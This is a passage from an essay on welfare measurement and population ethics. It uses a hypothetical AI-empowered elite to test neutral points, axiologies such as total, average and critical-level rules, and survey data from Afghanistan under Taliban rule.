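Economists who use these surveys count in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale, for one person, for one year. To value a life saved, they subtract the neutral point *N* from the person's expected score *W* in each remaining year and add up the results. Dupret and Plant give the example of someone who would live another thirty years at 7 out of 10. Leaving aside discounting and the grief of relatives,

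with *N* = 5: (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs,

with *N* = 2: (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 WELLBYs.

Saving this person is worth two and a half times as much in the second case, though nothing about the person's life has changed.

The choice of neutral point can change whether average welfare under an elite is positive or negative. If the population's average score is 3, its average welfare is −2 a year with a neutral point of 5 and +1 with a neutral point of 2. The choice also determines whether very low national scores, such as Afghanistan's, indicate negative average welfare.

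A neutral point of 5 has a clear rationale, since people at 5 are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But a substantial number of people worldwide score below 5, and it would be odd to conclude that extending their lives harms them. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0. Numbers between 0 and 5 avoid both problems but, as Dupret and Plant concede, lack a theoretical justification.

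Different measures may have different neutral points. A hedonist could put zero at 5 on a happiness scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If people who rate their life satisfaction at 2 tend to be about neutral in happiness, the two scores could describe the same life. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions.

National comparisons often use ladder scores, which adds a further complication. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a 2025 paper on subjective survey data, lists the wording of many such questions. The bottom of the ladder is the worst possible life for you, whereas the pilot's 0 meant extremely dissatisfied. Of the eight estimates, only IDinsight's 0.56 comes from a question Dupret and Plant describe as using a ladder, and it is based on 70 people.

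### What the survey scales can't record

A 0-to-10 scale gives the same score to a very dissatisfied office worker and a prisoner under torture if both choose 0. With a neutral point of 2, the worst welfare it can record is −2 and the best is +8. One person at the top then offsets four at the bottom, however terrible those four lives are. This biases the average upwards in worlds where the worst lives have the most effect on true average welfare.

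People with the same wellbeing may also report different scores because they use the numbers differently. When Samuelsson and colleagues asked respondents what 0 meant, 48% chose the least satisfied any human could possibly be, and 34% chose the least satisfied they personally could become. Someone who has read about prison camps might therefore rate an ordinary bad year 3, while someone thinking only of her own prospects might rate it 1.

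Random differences of this kind tend to cancel out in a large sample, but systematic ones don't. Researchers have tried to correct for them by having everyone rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. According to Samuelsson and colleagues, such studies generally find biases too small to reverse the sign of an effect. But it is easier to tell whether a policy raised scores than whether an average lies above zero welfare. If everyone reports one point too high, the error cancels out when two groups are compared but remains in the average.

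The steps on the scale may also represent unequal amounts of welfare. Suppose half a population scores 0, the other half scores 6, and the neutral point is 2. If all steps are equal, the two halves have welfare of −2 and +4, and the average is +1. If each step below 2 is three times as large as each step above it, the same survey answers put the first half at −6 and the average at −1.

The pilot offers some support for equal steps. About 56% of respondents said they used the scale that way, and when they rated the size of angles and other stimuli, their scores mostly followed a straight line. The line flattened at the top and bottom, though this could be because the researchers showed too narrow a range of stimuli. Respondents also said what heights, incomes and numbers of friends they would score 0, 5 and 10. The average heights were almost evenly spaced, at about 138, 169 and 197 centimetres,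 but the numbers of friends were 2, 10 and 26.

Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues interviewed 100 people at length to examine how they turn a judgement about their lives into a number (*Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, 2024). As the title indicates, the researchers found reasons to doubt that the answers are straightforwardly linear and comparable. Kaiser and other researchers also asked German respondents in 2022 how they use these scales, in a study that SOEP lists as *Evaluating the comparability of life satisfaction responses*.

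Evidence is scarcest at the bottom of the scale. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) used a YouGov survey to ask people how much each one-point improvement matters compared with a move from 2 to 3. The survey left out the steps below 2 because only about 1% of people in the UK report scores that low, and respondents might struggle to imagine such lives. An assessor would most need to understand those steps if an elite made most people miserable.

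### Health states valued below death

Health economists put full health at 1 and being dead at 0. They often use the time trade-off to place an illness between the two. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks someone to choose between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the person has no preference. If ten years in the state are as good to them as four in full health, the state's value *h* is 0.4, because 10*h* = 4.

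Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. To measure how bad they think it is, the interviewer can add ten years of full health before the illness begins, and ask how many years of full health alone would be just as good. If the answer is *x*,

10 + 10*h* = *x*, so *h* = (*x* − 10) ÷ 10.

Someone who would accept six healthy years instead of ten healthy years followed by ten with the illness is giving up four good years to avoid ten bad ones, so the illness gets a value of −0.4. If she would give up all ten healthy years, it gets −1. Like the 0 on a survey, −1 is the lowest possible score only because the method doesn't allow a lower one.

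An older version offers a choice between immediate death and *y* years in the state followed by 10 − *y* years in full health. If someone is indifferent between the two, *yh* + (10 − *y*) = 0, where *h* is the value of a year in the state, so *h* = −(10 − *y*) ÷ *y*. If *y* is five years, *h* is −1, but if *y* is three months, *h* is −39. A few answers as extreme as −39 could dominate an average, so researchers compressed the negative values to fit between 0 and −1. This makes the average easier to use but discards information about how much worse than death people think the worst states are.

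Researchers have assigned negative values to many health states. Much of this research uses EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. With three levels for each, there are 243 possible states. Dolan's 1997 values for the UK put about a third of them below death, with the worst at −0.594. Devlin and colleagues' 2018 values for England used five levels, which give 3,125 states, and put only about 5% below death, with the worst at −0.285. Changes in the questionnaire and the methods can evidently make a large difference. These percentages are shares of possible states, not of patients, and few people are in the worst states.

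Members of the public usually provide these values by imagining the illnesses, and patients often rate their own condition higher than outsiders do. Still, many respondents rate severe pain and incapacity as worse than being dead, at least when they expect years of it. An elite that inflicted such conditions on most people could push average welfare below zero on this scale. The scale is much less useful for assessing someone who is healthy but has no freedom.

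### The level of consumption at which welfare reaches zero

Economists often write the welfare of a year, *u*, as a function of consumption, *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ).

Here *c* is a multiple of present consumption, so *c* = 1 today. The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. With γ = 1, the formula becomes *ū* plus the natural logarithm of *c*. Some economic models of AI risk use the same function.

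The constant *ū* plays the same role as *b* in the earlier table of utilities. We can't infer it from choices between larger and smaller incomes, but we can infer it from choices about the risk of death, provided that we score being dead as zero. Suppose people value a year of life at six years' consumption. They would then give up 0.6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing that year, even though nobody can pay six times what they consume.

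At *c* = 1, a small extra amount of consumption adds an equal amount of welfare, so a year worth six years' consumption has a welfare of 6. With γ = 2, the formula is *u* = *ū* − 1/*c*, and the zero follows in three steps:

1. At present consumption, *ū* − 1 = 6, so *ū* = 7.
2. Welfare is zero when 7 − 1/*c* = 0.
3. Therefore *c* = 1/7, or about 14% of present consumption.

With logarithmic utility, *ū* = 6, so welfare is zero when the logarithm of *c* is −6, or when *c* is about 0.25% of present consumption. The two zero points differ by a factor of nearly sixty, even though both calculations start from the same value of life.

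The factor of six is plausible for the United States. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.2 million in 2023. Spread evenly over forty remaining years, that is $330,000 a year, about six times average consumption of roughly $56,000. Discounting future years at 3% raises the ratio to about ten. The UK Treasury's value of £70,000 for a year in full health, in 2020–21 prices, is only three or four times British household consumption per head. For a year worth *v* years' consumption, the general result is

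*c* at zero welfare = [1 + (γ − 1)*v*]^(−1 ÷ (γ − 1)),

which gives these percentages of present consumption:

| Value of a year, in years' consumption | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 16% | 25% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 6% | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

With γ = 2, the zero point is one seventh of average American consumption, or about $8,000 a year. Well over half of humanity lives on less than that, which would mean that most people now alive have negative welfare. The logarithmic zero is about $140 a year, or 38 cents a day, which is too little to survive on, so poverty would kill people before it made their lives worse than neutral. Both results are hard to believe. The data can't settle the matter, because the people who reveal what they would pay for safety mostly live far above either zero, and economists have to extrapolate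 well beyond the choices they have observed.

The function also counts only consumption. A well-fed prisoner with excellent medical care could consume far more than the supposed zero and still have a terrible life, and a poor villager with close friends could have a good life while consuming less than that zero. An assessor can use the income method to ask how poor an elite would have to leave people before their lives became bad, but not to estimate the harm from cruelty or fear.

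## Choosing between total, average and other sums

Even with a welfare score for every person, an assessor needs a rule for combining billions of scores into a judgement of a whole world. Philosophers call these rules population axiologies, and the total and the average are the best known. Suppose one million people control advanced AI and have a welfare of +10 each, while the other 7.999 billion people have a welfare of −1 each. The first group adds 10 million to the total and the second subtracts 7.999 billion, so total welfare is −7.989 billion and the average is about −0.9986. With figures this lopsided, nearly all proposed rules give a negative result.

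### What goes into each sum

Three common rules adjust people's scores before adding them up:

critical-level sum = (*w*₁ − *L*) + (*w*₂ − *L*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *L*) = total − *nL*,

priority-weighted sum = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ),

suffering-weighted sum = (sum of positive scores) + *s* × (sum of negative scores).

Here *L* is the critical level, and a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *L*. The function *f* always rises with welfare, but more slowly the better off someone is, so a gain for a badly off person counts for more than an equal gain for a well-off one. The weight *s* is greater than 1, so bad lives count for more than they would without it.

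*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) compares additive rules, such as the total, with rules in which one life's contribution depends on who else exists, such as the average. Variable-value rules multiply the average by a factor that grows with population but levels off, so they resemble the total in small populations and the average in large ones. Rank-weighted rules rank people from worst off to best off and give each person a smaller weight than the one before.

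| Rule | Elite world | World with no people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −7.989 billion | 0 |
| Average | −0.9986 | undefined |
| Critical level of 2 | −23.989 billion | 0 |
| Bad lives count double | −15.988 billion | 0 |
| Only bad lives count | −7.999 billion | 0 |
| Variable value, factor levelling off at 10 | −9.986 | undefined |
| Rank-weighted, weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on | −9 | 0 |
| Sider's rule, weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on | +90 | 0 |

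The positive result comes from a rule by the philosopher Theodore Sider, discussed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000). The rule ranks good lives and bad lives separately. It gives full weight to the best good life and the worst bad one, and progressively less to each life after them. With these weights, the million good lives and the 7.999 billion bad lives each count as ten lives, so the rulers contribute +100 and their subjects −10. Sider rejected the rule because of what it implied about distribution.

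When two outcomes have the same number of people, the total and the average rank them alike, because the total is the average multiplied by that number. Neither ranking requires a zero point. When the numbers differ, ranking by total does require one, as the earlier comparison of ten people with five showed. Ranking by average still doesn't, because adding the same amount to everyone's score raises every average equally. Someone who ranks worlds by average welfare therefore needs a zero only to say whether an average is negative, which doesn't affect the ranking. A critical-level sum requires the position of *L* instead of zero. A suffering-weighted sum requires a zero even when the population is fixed, because the extra weight begins there.

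### Raising the average by adding bad lives

Suppose the rulers of the elite world create another eight billion subjects, each with a welfare of −0.5, without affecting anyone else. Total welfare falls to −11.989 billion, but average welfare rises to about −0.75. If a higher average makes a world better, then adding eight billion lives that are bad for the people living them has improved this one.

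Parfit used a similar case against the average view. In his Hell Three, everyone has a life much worse than nothing except the sadistic tyrants who torment them. The tyrants say, truthfully, that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that people ought to have those children, which Parfit called an absurd conclusion. Arrhenius turns the objection into the principle that adding people with negative welfare, without affecting anybody else, makes a population worse. The average view and variable-value rules both violate this principle.

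Average welfare seems hard to defend as a measure of which world is better, but it is still useful for describing how well people live in a given world. The claim that average welfare could be negative requires only this descriptive use, so someone can argue that elite rule would make the average life bad without accepting that a higher average is always an improvement.

### A world with no people

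A world with no people has a total welfare of zero but no average, because the average would be zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas set such worlds aside for this reason. So the average view can't rank elite rule against extinction if only future people count.

If past people count as well, the average view can rank extinction above or below the elite world, depending on how good past lives were. Suppose 100 billion people lived before the elite world, which is roughly the estimated number of humans who have ever lived, and their average welfare was +2. Extinction would leave the average at 2, and the elite world would lower it to about 1.78, so extinction would be better. If past lives averaged −2, the elite world would raise the average to about −1.93, and extinction would be worse. The average view compares future lives with past ones instead of with zero, so with a past average of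 +2, even a future in which everyone had a welfare of +1 would be worse than extinction.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. If enough people exist whose welfare we can't affect, the average view ranks our options the same way as a critical-level view, with those people's average welfare as the critical level.

Including animals changes the critical level again. By a conservative estimate in the same paper, 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the event that killed the dinosaurs. Even weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, they count for as much as about 23 trillion humans. If these mammals' average welfare is close to zero, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible, the average view ranks our options almost exactly as the total view does. They acknowledge that any claim about these animals' welfare is enormously speculative.

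### Rulers with enormous welfare

Each ruler in the elite world would need a welfare of +7,999 to bring the total to zero. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an extreme case, a "utility monster" that gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that maximising total welfare would mean sacrificing everyone to it. The million rulers would together be such a monster if each had a welfare of +8,000. Total and average welfare would then both be slightly positive, though 7.999 billion people would still have bad lives.

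A welfare of 8,000 is 800 times the rulers' current +10, and nobody knows whether any mind could have it. Very long lives wouldn't be enough to offset the subjects' losses. A ruler who gained 10 a year for 64,000 years would offset one generation of 7,999 subjects who each lost 1 a year for 80 years. But 800 generations of subjects would live and die in that time, and the sum for each year would still be −7.989 billion. The rulers could offset their subjects more easily by becoming more numerous, since about 800 million rulers at +10 would be enough.

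The main reason to count the rulers' welfare in full is impartiality, which Thornley calls Anonymity in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Under this principle, two populations with the same number of lives at each welfare level are equally good, whoever is living them. Some people would object to counting the rulers' welfare at all, but if we discount it because the rulers are wicked, we are judging what they deserve instead of measuring how well everyone's life goes.

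The case for discounting pleasure taken in cruelty is better. The economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and malice from his version of utilitarianism. An assessor could do the same and still count a tyrant's enjoyment of food or friendship. This would barely change the average in the elite world, because leaving the rulers out altogether lowers it only from −0.9986 to −1.

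Priority weighting can rule out a utility monster of any size, but only if the value of one person's welfare has a ceiling. One function with a ceiling is

*f*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*w*),

which never reaches 1, however high *w* is. At −1, each subject contributes about −1.72. A million rulers can therefore contribute at most 1 million, against −13.7 billion from their subjects. If bad lives simply count double, there is no ceiling, and rulers at +15,998 would bring the sum to zero.

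### Extra weight for suffering

Giving bad lives extra weight makes the elite world's sum more negative, and in less extreme cases it can turn a positive sum negative. In the earlier ten-person example of mild elite rule, the good lives add up to 21 and the bad ones to −12, so the weighted sum is 21 − 12*s*, which is negative for any *s* above 1.75. Two assessors who agree about all ten lives can therefore disagree about whether the population has positive value.

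The most extreme view of this kind is strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. If only bad lives count, any world that contains one, including the present world, is worse than an empty world. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who could painlessly kill everybody would then have a duty to do so.

Arrhenius proposes a modest limit on this kind of priority. For some number *n*, adding *n* excellent lives and one slightly bad life should be at least as good as adding *n* + 1 lives that are barely good. A finite *s* meets this condition. The maximin rule ranks worlds by their worst-off person and fails the condition, because under it no number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life.

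Assessors who want to give suffering extra weight also have to decide whether to do so when scoring each person's welfare or when adding up the scores. If pain already counts double in each person's score, doubling the negative scores afterwards gives the same pain extra weight twice. If only negative whole-life scores get extra weight, terrible years in lives that are good overall get none.

### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

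On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare without extra weights, adding a bad life always lowers the total, but enough barely good lives can outweigh almost anything. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022) compares ten people at a welfare of 10, a decent quality of life, with 101 people at 1, who are barely surviving in poverty. The totals are 100 and 101, so the second group is better on the total view. Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the general result that, for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

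On the total view, an elite could make up for any amount of misery by creating enough mildly contented people. Arrhenius (2011) points out in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that a population that includes people with dreadful lives can have a higher total than one in which everyone flourishes, provided it also has enough people with barely good lives. Adding eight billion people at +1 to the elite world would raise its total to +11 million.

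There is an argument for accepting the repugnant conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out step by step:

1. Start with a population of excellent lives, and add some people whose lives are worth living but less good. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Compare the result with an equally large population in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above the average after step 1 but below the level in the original population. The equal population seems better, since it has both a higher average and more equality.
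3. So the larger, equal population is better than the original one, assuming all these populations are comparable.
4. Repeat the steps until everyone has a life barely worth living.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps, and each is plausible on its own.

The average view avoids the conclusion in Sakamoto's example but leads to a different problem. Adding one hundred people at +1 to the ten people at 10 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add one person with a bad life than a hundred people with good ones. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

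The average view may not avoid the repugnant conclusion either. If 100 billion past lives averaged zero, adding one million people at +10 would raise the average by 0.0001, and adding twenty million at +1 would raise it by almost twice as much. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson also dispute the standard reading that the conclusion is a special problem for total utilitarianism and similar views.

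### Critical levels and critical ranges

With a critical level of 2, the 101 people at +1 have a sum of −101, which is worse than the +80 for the ten people at 10. Parfit (2016) noted that views like this still imply a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion. For example, 900 people at 2.1 have a sum of +90, which is better than the ten people's +80.

A drawback of setting the critical level at 2 is that lives between 0 and 2 count as making the world worse, even though they are good for the people living them. If eight billion people all had a welfare of +1, their critical-level sum would be −8 billion, although none of them would have a bad life. With 24 billion such people, the sum would be −24 billion, lower than the elite world's −23.989 billion. This illustrates what Arrhenius calls the strong sadistic conclusion, that any population of people with bad lives is better than some population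 of people with good ones. An assessor who reports a negative sum under elite rule must therefore say whether a critical level above zero produced it.

Broome sets his critical level above zero. One of his reasons is that a life neutral at every moment might be as bad as a lifelong coma, so it would be better if it never started. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, replies that if this badness were bad for the person, the life wouldn't be neutral for her, and if it comes from the life being meaningless, it doesn't lower her welfare. Someone could score zero at every moment because her worthwhile struggles exactly balanced her satisfactions.

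Broome's other reason is that a positive level favours longer lives. One person with a welfare of 1 in each of four periods contributes 4 − *L*, while two people who each live for two such periods contribute a total of 4 − 2*L*. This seems to explain why parents should save their child instead of letting it die and having another. Bykvist thinks this intuition comes from parents' duties and from the fact that the existing child would lose something, while a child who is never conceived loses nothing. He recommends setting the level at zero and accepting the repugnant conclusion as the lesser evil.

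Another response is to use a range of critical levels. One population is then at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as high at every level in the range. Thornley compares one person at 5 with three people at 2. At a critical level of 0 the sums are 5 and 6, and at a level of 4 they are 1 and −6. If both levels are in the range, neither population is better, and they aren't equally good either.

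Suppose the range runs from 0 to 2. The elite world is worse than an empty world at every level in that range, so it is worse overall. A world of eight billion people at +1 has a sum of +8 billion at level 0 and −8 billion at level 2, so it is neither better nor worse than an empty one.

The difficulty, which Thornley calls greediness, is that adding neutral lives can stop good lives from making a world better than an empty one, or bad lives from making it worse. A world of ten people, each with a welfare of 10, has sums between 80 and 100, so it is better than an empty world. If we add fifty people who spend their whole lives in a coma, with a welfare of zero, the sums range from −20 to 100. The world is then no longer better than an empty one, even though the addition brought nothing good or bad to anyone.

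More inventive rules also have drawbacks. Arrhenius proved that if a complete ranking depends only on welfare and meets three modest conditions, it leads to the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or a preference for some unequal population over an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. Sakamoto avoids the first two with a capped priority-weighted sum plus a bonus that applies only if everyone's welfare is above zero. Adding one neutral life to a flourishing world can therefore make it much worse, because the world loses the bonus. Worlds with at least one bad life get no bonus, so Sakamoto's rule ranks them exactly as a priority-weighted sum does.

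### Who counts, and when

An average can cover everyone alive at a given moment or everyone who lives during some period. The first kind rises if the rulers kill people whose welfare is below average. In the elite world, killing all the subjects would raise it from −0.9986 to +10. It can rise even when the victims have good lives. Suppose half of a population gains 6 units of welfare a year, the other half gains 2, and everyone lives to 80. The average at any moment is 4. If the rulers kill the less fortunate half at age 40, the average among the survivors is 6.

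Counting whole lifetimes corrects this, because the victims remain in the calculation. Their lifetime welfare falls from 160 to 80, and the average lifetime falls from 320 to 280. Averaging over all the years people live still leaves out the years the victims lost, so the average rises from 4 to about 4.7. Yearly averages help separate life under an elite from life before it, but an assessor who uses them should also report deaths and total welfare.

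Even the average of lifetime welfare rises if the rulers kill people whose remaining years would have been bad. Someone whose welfare is −1 every year has a lifetime total of −40 if killed at 40, compared with −80 if they live to 80. One can still think this killing is terribly wrong, since welfare sums leave out people's rights and their wishes about their own lives.

How an assessor combines periods can also change whether average welfare comes out positive or negative. Imagine ten billion people living under an elite in one century at an average of −1, followed by one billion in the next century at +5. The mean of the two centuries' averages is +2, but the average over all eleven billion lives is about −0.45. The results differ because the first method gives each person in the later century ten times the weight of each person in the earlier one.

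Some people would leave the past out, since we can't change it. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can put two planners in conflict even if they share a goal and know all the facts. Each planner wants the highest average welfare among people alive at or after their own decision. The first must create one person, either with a welfare of 0, who will be gone before the second planner chooses, or with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive. The second can create three people at 5 or one at 6.

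If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second will create the one at 6, because 6 is higher than 5. The first planner's average will then be 3. If the first planner creates the miserable person at −1, the second will prefer the three at 5, which gives both planners an average of 3.5. So the first planner creates the person at −1. Both would have done better with the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, but neither can bring that about alone.

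### Comparing people with themselves

The online survey article *Population Ethics* lists five families of views. One of them, *person-affecting views*, focuses on what outcomes do to particular people. If a woman would have a welfare of 6 without an elite and −1 under one, she loses 7. This comparison doesn't require deciding what level of welfare counts as zero, and one can add up the losses of everyone who lives in both futures.

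The person-affecting view is much harder to apply to later generations. A century of elite rule would change who meets whom and when they have children, so almost nobody born near the end of it would have existed otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, elite rule isn't worse for these people, however bad their lives are, because they have no life in the other future to compare with this one. Many people find this unacceptable and add an asymmetry, on which a future person's misery counts against creating her but her happiness doesn't count in favour.

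The asymmetry again requires a zero, since we have to know which future lives would be bad. If we count only unborn people, it also makes a future with even a few bad lives worse than extinction, however many others would flourish. Extinction would kill the people already alive, so what matters for them is whether their remaining years under the elite would be worth living, which they may not be even if their lives as a whole are good.

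## What people living under severe oppression report

The −1 assigned to each subject of the elite world was invented, but real scores exist for some people who have very little say over their own lives. The lowest come from Afghanistan, where the Taliban, an Islamist movement, retook power in August 2021 and have since barred girls from school beyond sixth grade and women from most kinds of work. Hardly any scores exist for people in slavery, prison camps or closed dictatorships, so an assessor has to rely on testimony.

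### Life ratings in Afghanistan

Afghanistan comes last of 147 countries in the *World Happiness Report* rankings (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026, *International evidence on happiness and social media*). Its average ladder score is 1.446, compared with 3.251 for Sierra Leone, which is 146th. Afghan women averaged 1.26 and men 1.63, the widest gap between the sexes in any edition of the report. The rankings normally combine three years of interviews, but the Afghan figures come from 2023 alone because surveys weren't feasible in 2024 or 2025.

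The average was slightly lower the year before. *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history* (Pereira, 2025) describes a study by the psychologist Levi Stutzman and colleagues that found an average of 1.28 in 2022, lower than any score from more than 170 countries since 1946. Two in three Afghans chose 0 or 1. The average Afghan respondent expected to be at 1.02 in five years, whereas people elsewhere usually expect their lives to improve.

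Gallup's *Afghans Lose Hope Under the Taliban* (2022) reports that 98% of Afghans were "suffering" that year, and that 26% rated their lives at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Gallup counts people as suffering if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or lower. This category is much wider than negative welfare, since a rating of 4 is above six of researchers' eight estimates of the neutral point. The 26% figure is more useful for judging how many lives were bad.

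The share of Afghan women satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives then fell further, from 29% in 2022 to 11% in July 2023 (Nusratty and Ray, 2023, *Freedom Fades, Suffering Remains for Women in Afghanistan*). This was the lowest figure Gallup had found in any population. Yet the national ladder score rose slightly between the same two surveys, from 1.28 to about 1.45. Perhaps hunger or violence had eased, people had begun to get used to their situation, or the rise was partly chance.

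Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people per country. With that many answers bunched near the bottom of the ladder, random error in the Afghan average is probably little more than a tenth of a point. The people Gallup doesn't interview are a bigger problem. Its documentation for a 2013 survey describes a sample of civilians aged 15 and over who live outside institutions, and allows interviewers to skip areas where they would be in danger. That leaves out prisoners, children and some people in the most violent districts. Those it does interview might give a higher score if they suspect that the interviewer reports to the authorities, or a lower one if they hope that the survey will bring aid.

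### Whether 1.45 is below zero

The national average lies below six of the eight estimates of the neutral point collected by Dupret and Plant and above the other two. Subtracting some of those estimates from the 2023 scores gives the following welfare per year, assuming that Afghans and the people who supplied the estimates use the numbers in the same way:

| Neutral point | All Afghans | Women | Men |
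|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | +0.89 | +0.70 | +1.07 |
| 1.26 | +0.19 | 0 | +0.37 |
| 2.00 | −0.55 | −0.74 | −0.37 |
| 2.54 | −1.09 | −1.28 | −0.91 |
| 5.30 | −3.85 | −4.04 | −3.67 |

The estimates answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to judge whether the Afghan average is negative by counting the six that make it negative against the two that don't. The 0.56, which makes the average positive, is the only estimate from a ladder question, but the people in Ghana and Kenya who answered it may have had quite different lives in mind. None of the eight surveys included Afghans. Women's average matches the British estimate of 1.26 only by coincidence.

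The bottom of the ladder is a person's own worst possible life, so a woman confined to her home might choose 1 because she can imagine few worse lives open to her. Her choice shows how she ranks her life among the lives she could have, but not whether she thinks it is better or worse than no life.

If the neutral point on the ladder is 2 or higher, and Afghans use the ladder much as other people do, then the Afghan adults Gallup could reach had negative welfare on average in 2023. This conclusion covers only that year. It doesn't establish that their welfare was negative over their whole lives, or that their lives weren't worth continuing.

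Average welfare can be above zero while most people's welfare is below zero, even when the average answer is near the bottom of the scale. If the neutral point is 1.26, Afghanistan's 2022 average of 1.28 is just above it, but the two in three Afghans who answered 0 or 1 are below it. If the neutral point is 0.56, only the 26% who answered 0 are below it.

A hedonist would want to know how people feel from day to day. Helliwell and colleagues find that positive emotions are less common in Afghanistan than anywhere else, and that the country is among the five with the most frequent negative emotions. These measures come from yes-or-no questions about the previous day, so they don't record how strong the feelings were. People can still feel a fair amount of pleasure in bad times. In 2018, Afghans rated their lives at 2.7. That year, 36% had smiled or laughed a lot the day before and 48% had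 felt enjoyment, while 52% had worried for much of the day (Crabtree 2018, *Afghans' Misery Reflected in Record-Low Well-Being Measures*).

Other surveys suggest that Afghans felt much worse under the Taliban. In *The association of the quality of life with Afghan households’ food insecurity*, the score for positive feeling fell from about 65 before the takeover to 34 afterwards, and overall quality of life fell by 39%. *Health survey on anxiety, depression, and stress in Afghanistan* found symptoms of depression in 77.6% of women and 65.5% of men. But symptoms vary widely in severity, and many people with depression have lives that are good for them.

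### Oppression, war and hunger

About half of the drop in Afghans' average life rating between 2016 and 2022 came before the Taliban returned to power. The average fell from 4.2 in 2016 to 2.7 in 2018, while an elected government still held Kabul and the war was getting worse, and then to 1.28 in 2022. More than six in ten Afghans were already suffering by Gallup's definition in 2014 (Crabtree, *Suffering in Afghanistan Hits Record High*), and 85% were by 2018 (Crabtree, *Inside Afghanistan*).

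The later drop also had several causes. Pereira lists earthquakes, drought, cuts in foreign aid, the COVID-19 pandemic and economic collapse alongside the Taliban's policies. Many Afghans were also hungry. In 2018, 57% said there had been times in the past year when they couldn't afford food, and UNDP's later *Afghanistan Socioeconomic Review* puts the share who can't meet their subsistence needs at 74%.

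Comparing women with men removes some of these other causes, because both live through the same droughts and the same economic collapse, but the harshest restrictions apply only to women. For much of the previous decade, men had been more likely than women to be suffering, according to Gallup's *Suffering Reaches Unprecedented Levels in Afghanistan* (2022), and in the 2013 *World Happiness Report* the sexes didn't differ significantly. By 2023 women were 0.37 points lower. (Helliwell and colleagues describe men's ratings as 30% higher than women's, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero.)

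A gap of 0.37 looks small for such a drastic loss of freedom, and it probably understates the harm. Men live under the Taliban too, and many must be distressed about their wives and daughters, which would lower men's ratings and narrow the gap. Women already near the bottom of the ladder also have little room to go lower. On the other hand, men and women shared a large part of the fall in Afghan ratings, as one would expect if hunger and insecurity caused much of it.

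In 2021, all of the poorest fifth of Afghans were suffering, compared with 86% of the richest fifth. A year later, at least 95% of every income group was suffering. The small protection that a higher income had offered was almost gone, which might mean that something besides poverty was making people miserable. But many of the richest fifth would be poor elsewhere, and the economy had deteriorated for them too.

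Oppression and poverty can't be completely separated, because oppression causes poverty. A widow who is forbidden to work can go hungry even in a country with plenty of food. UNDP treats restoring women's rights as essential to economic recovery. An assessment of whether an AI-enabled elite would make lives bad should therefore count poverty caused by the elite's oppression as harm done by the elite.

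Undemocratic rule without war or hunger doesn't produce scores anywhere near Afghanistan's. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, averages 6.817 in the rankings, almost the same as the United States at 6.816. China averages 6.074 and Iran 5.151. Syria had been a dictatorship for decades before its civil war, but *The impact of the Syrian conflict on population well-being* found that its wellbeing was then similar to that of other regions, and that it fell much more steeply than in neighbouring countries between 2008 and 2015. Some people in dictatorships surely give interviewers safe answers, and little can be learned about persecuted minorities from an average. The rankings also leave out North Korea and Eritrea, two of the most repressive states.

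Helliwell and colleagues estimate how life ratings vary with freedom when income, health, social support, generosity and corruption stay the same. If the share of people satisfied with their freedom is 10% instead of 80%, the predicted average is about 1.1 points lower. Starting from the 2022 world average of 5.48, that would be about 4.4, below only the two highest neutral points. The calculation is based on a correlation between countries, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone took freedom away for good. It also assumes that people keep their income and their friends. Helliwell and colleagues' imaginary "Dystopia", which has the world's worst national averages on all six measures, has a predicted score of 1.16.

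### Slaves, prisoners and refugees

Other rulers have treated people far worse than Afghanistan's have. Historical records of slavery and prison camps describe lives that most of us would readily call bad, but the people who suffered most were the least likely to leave an account.

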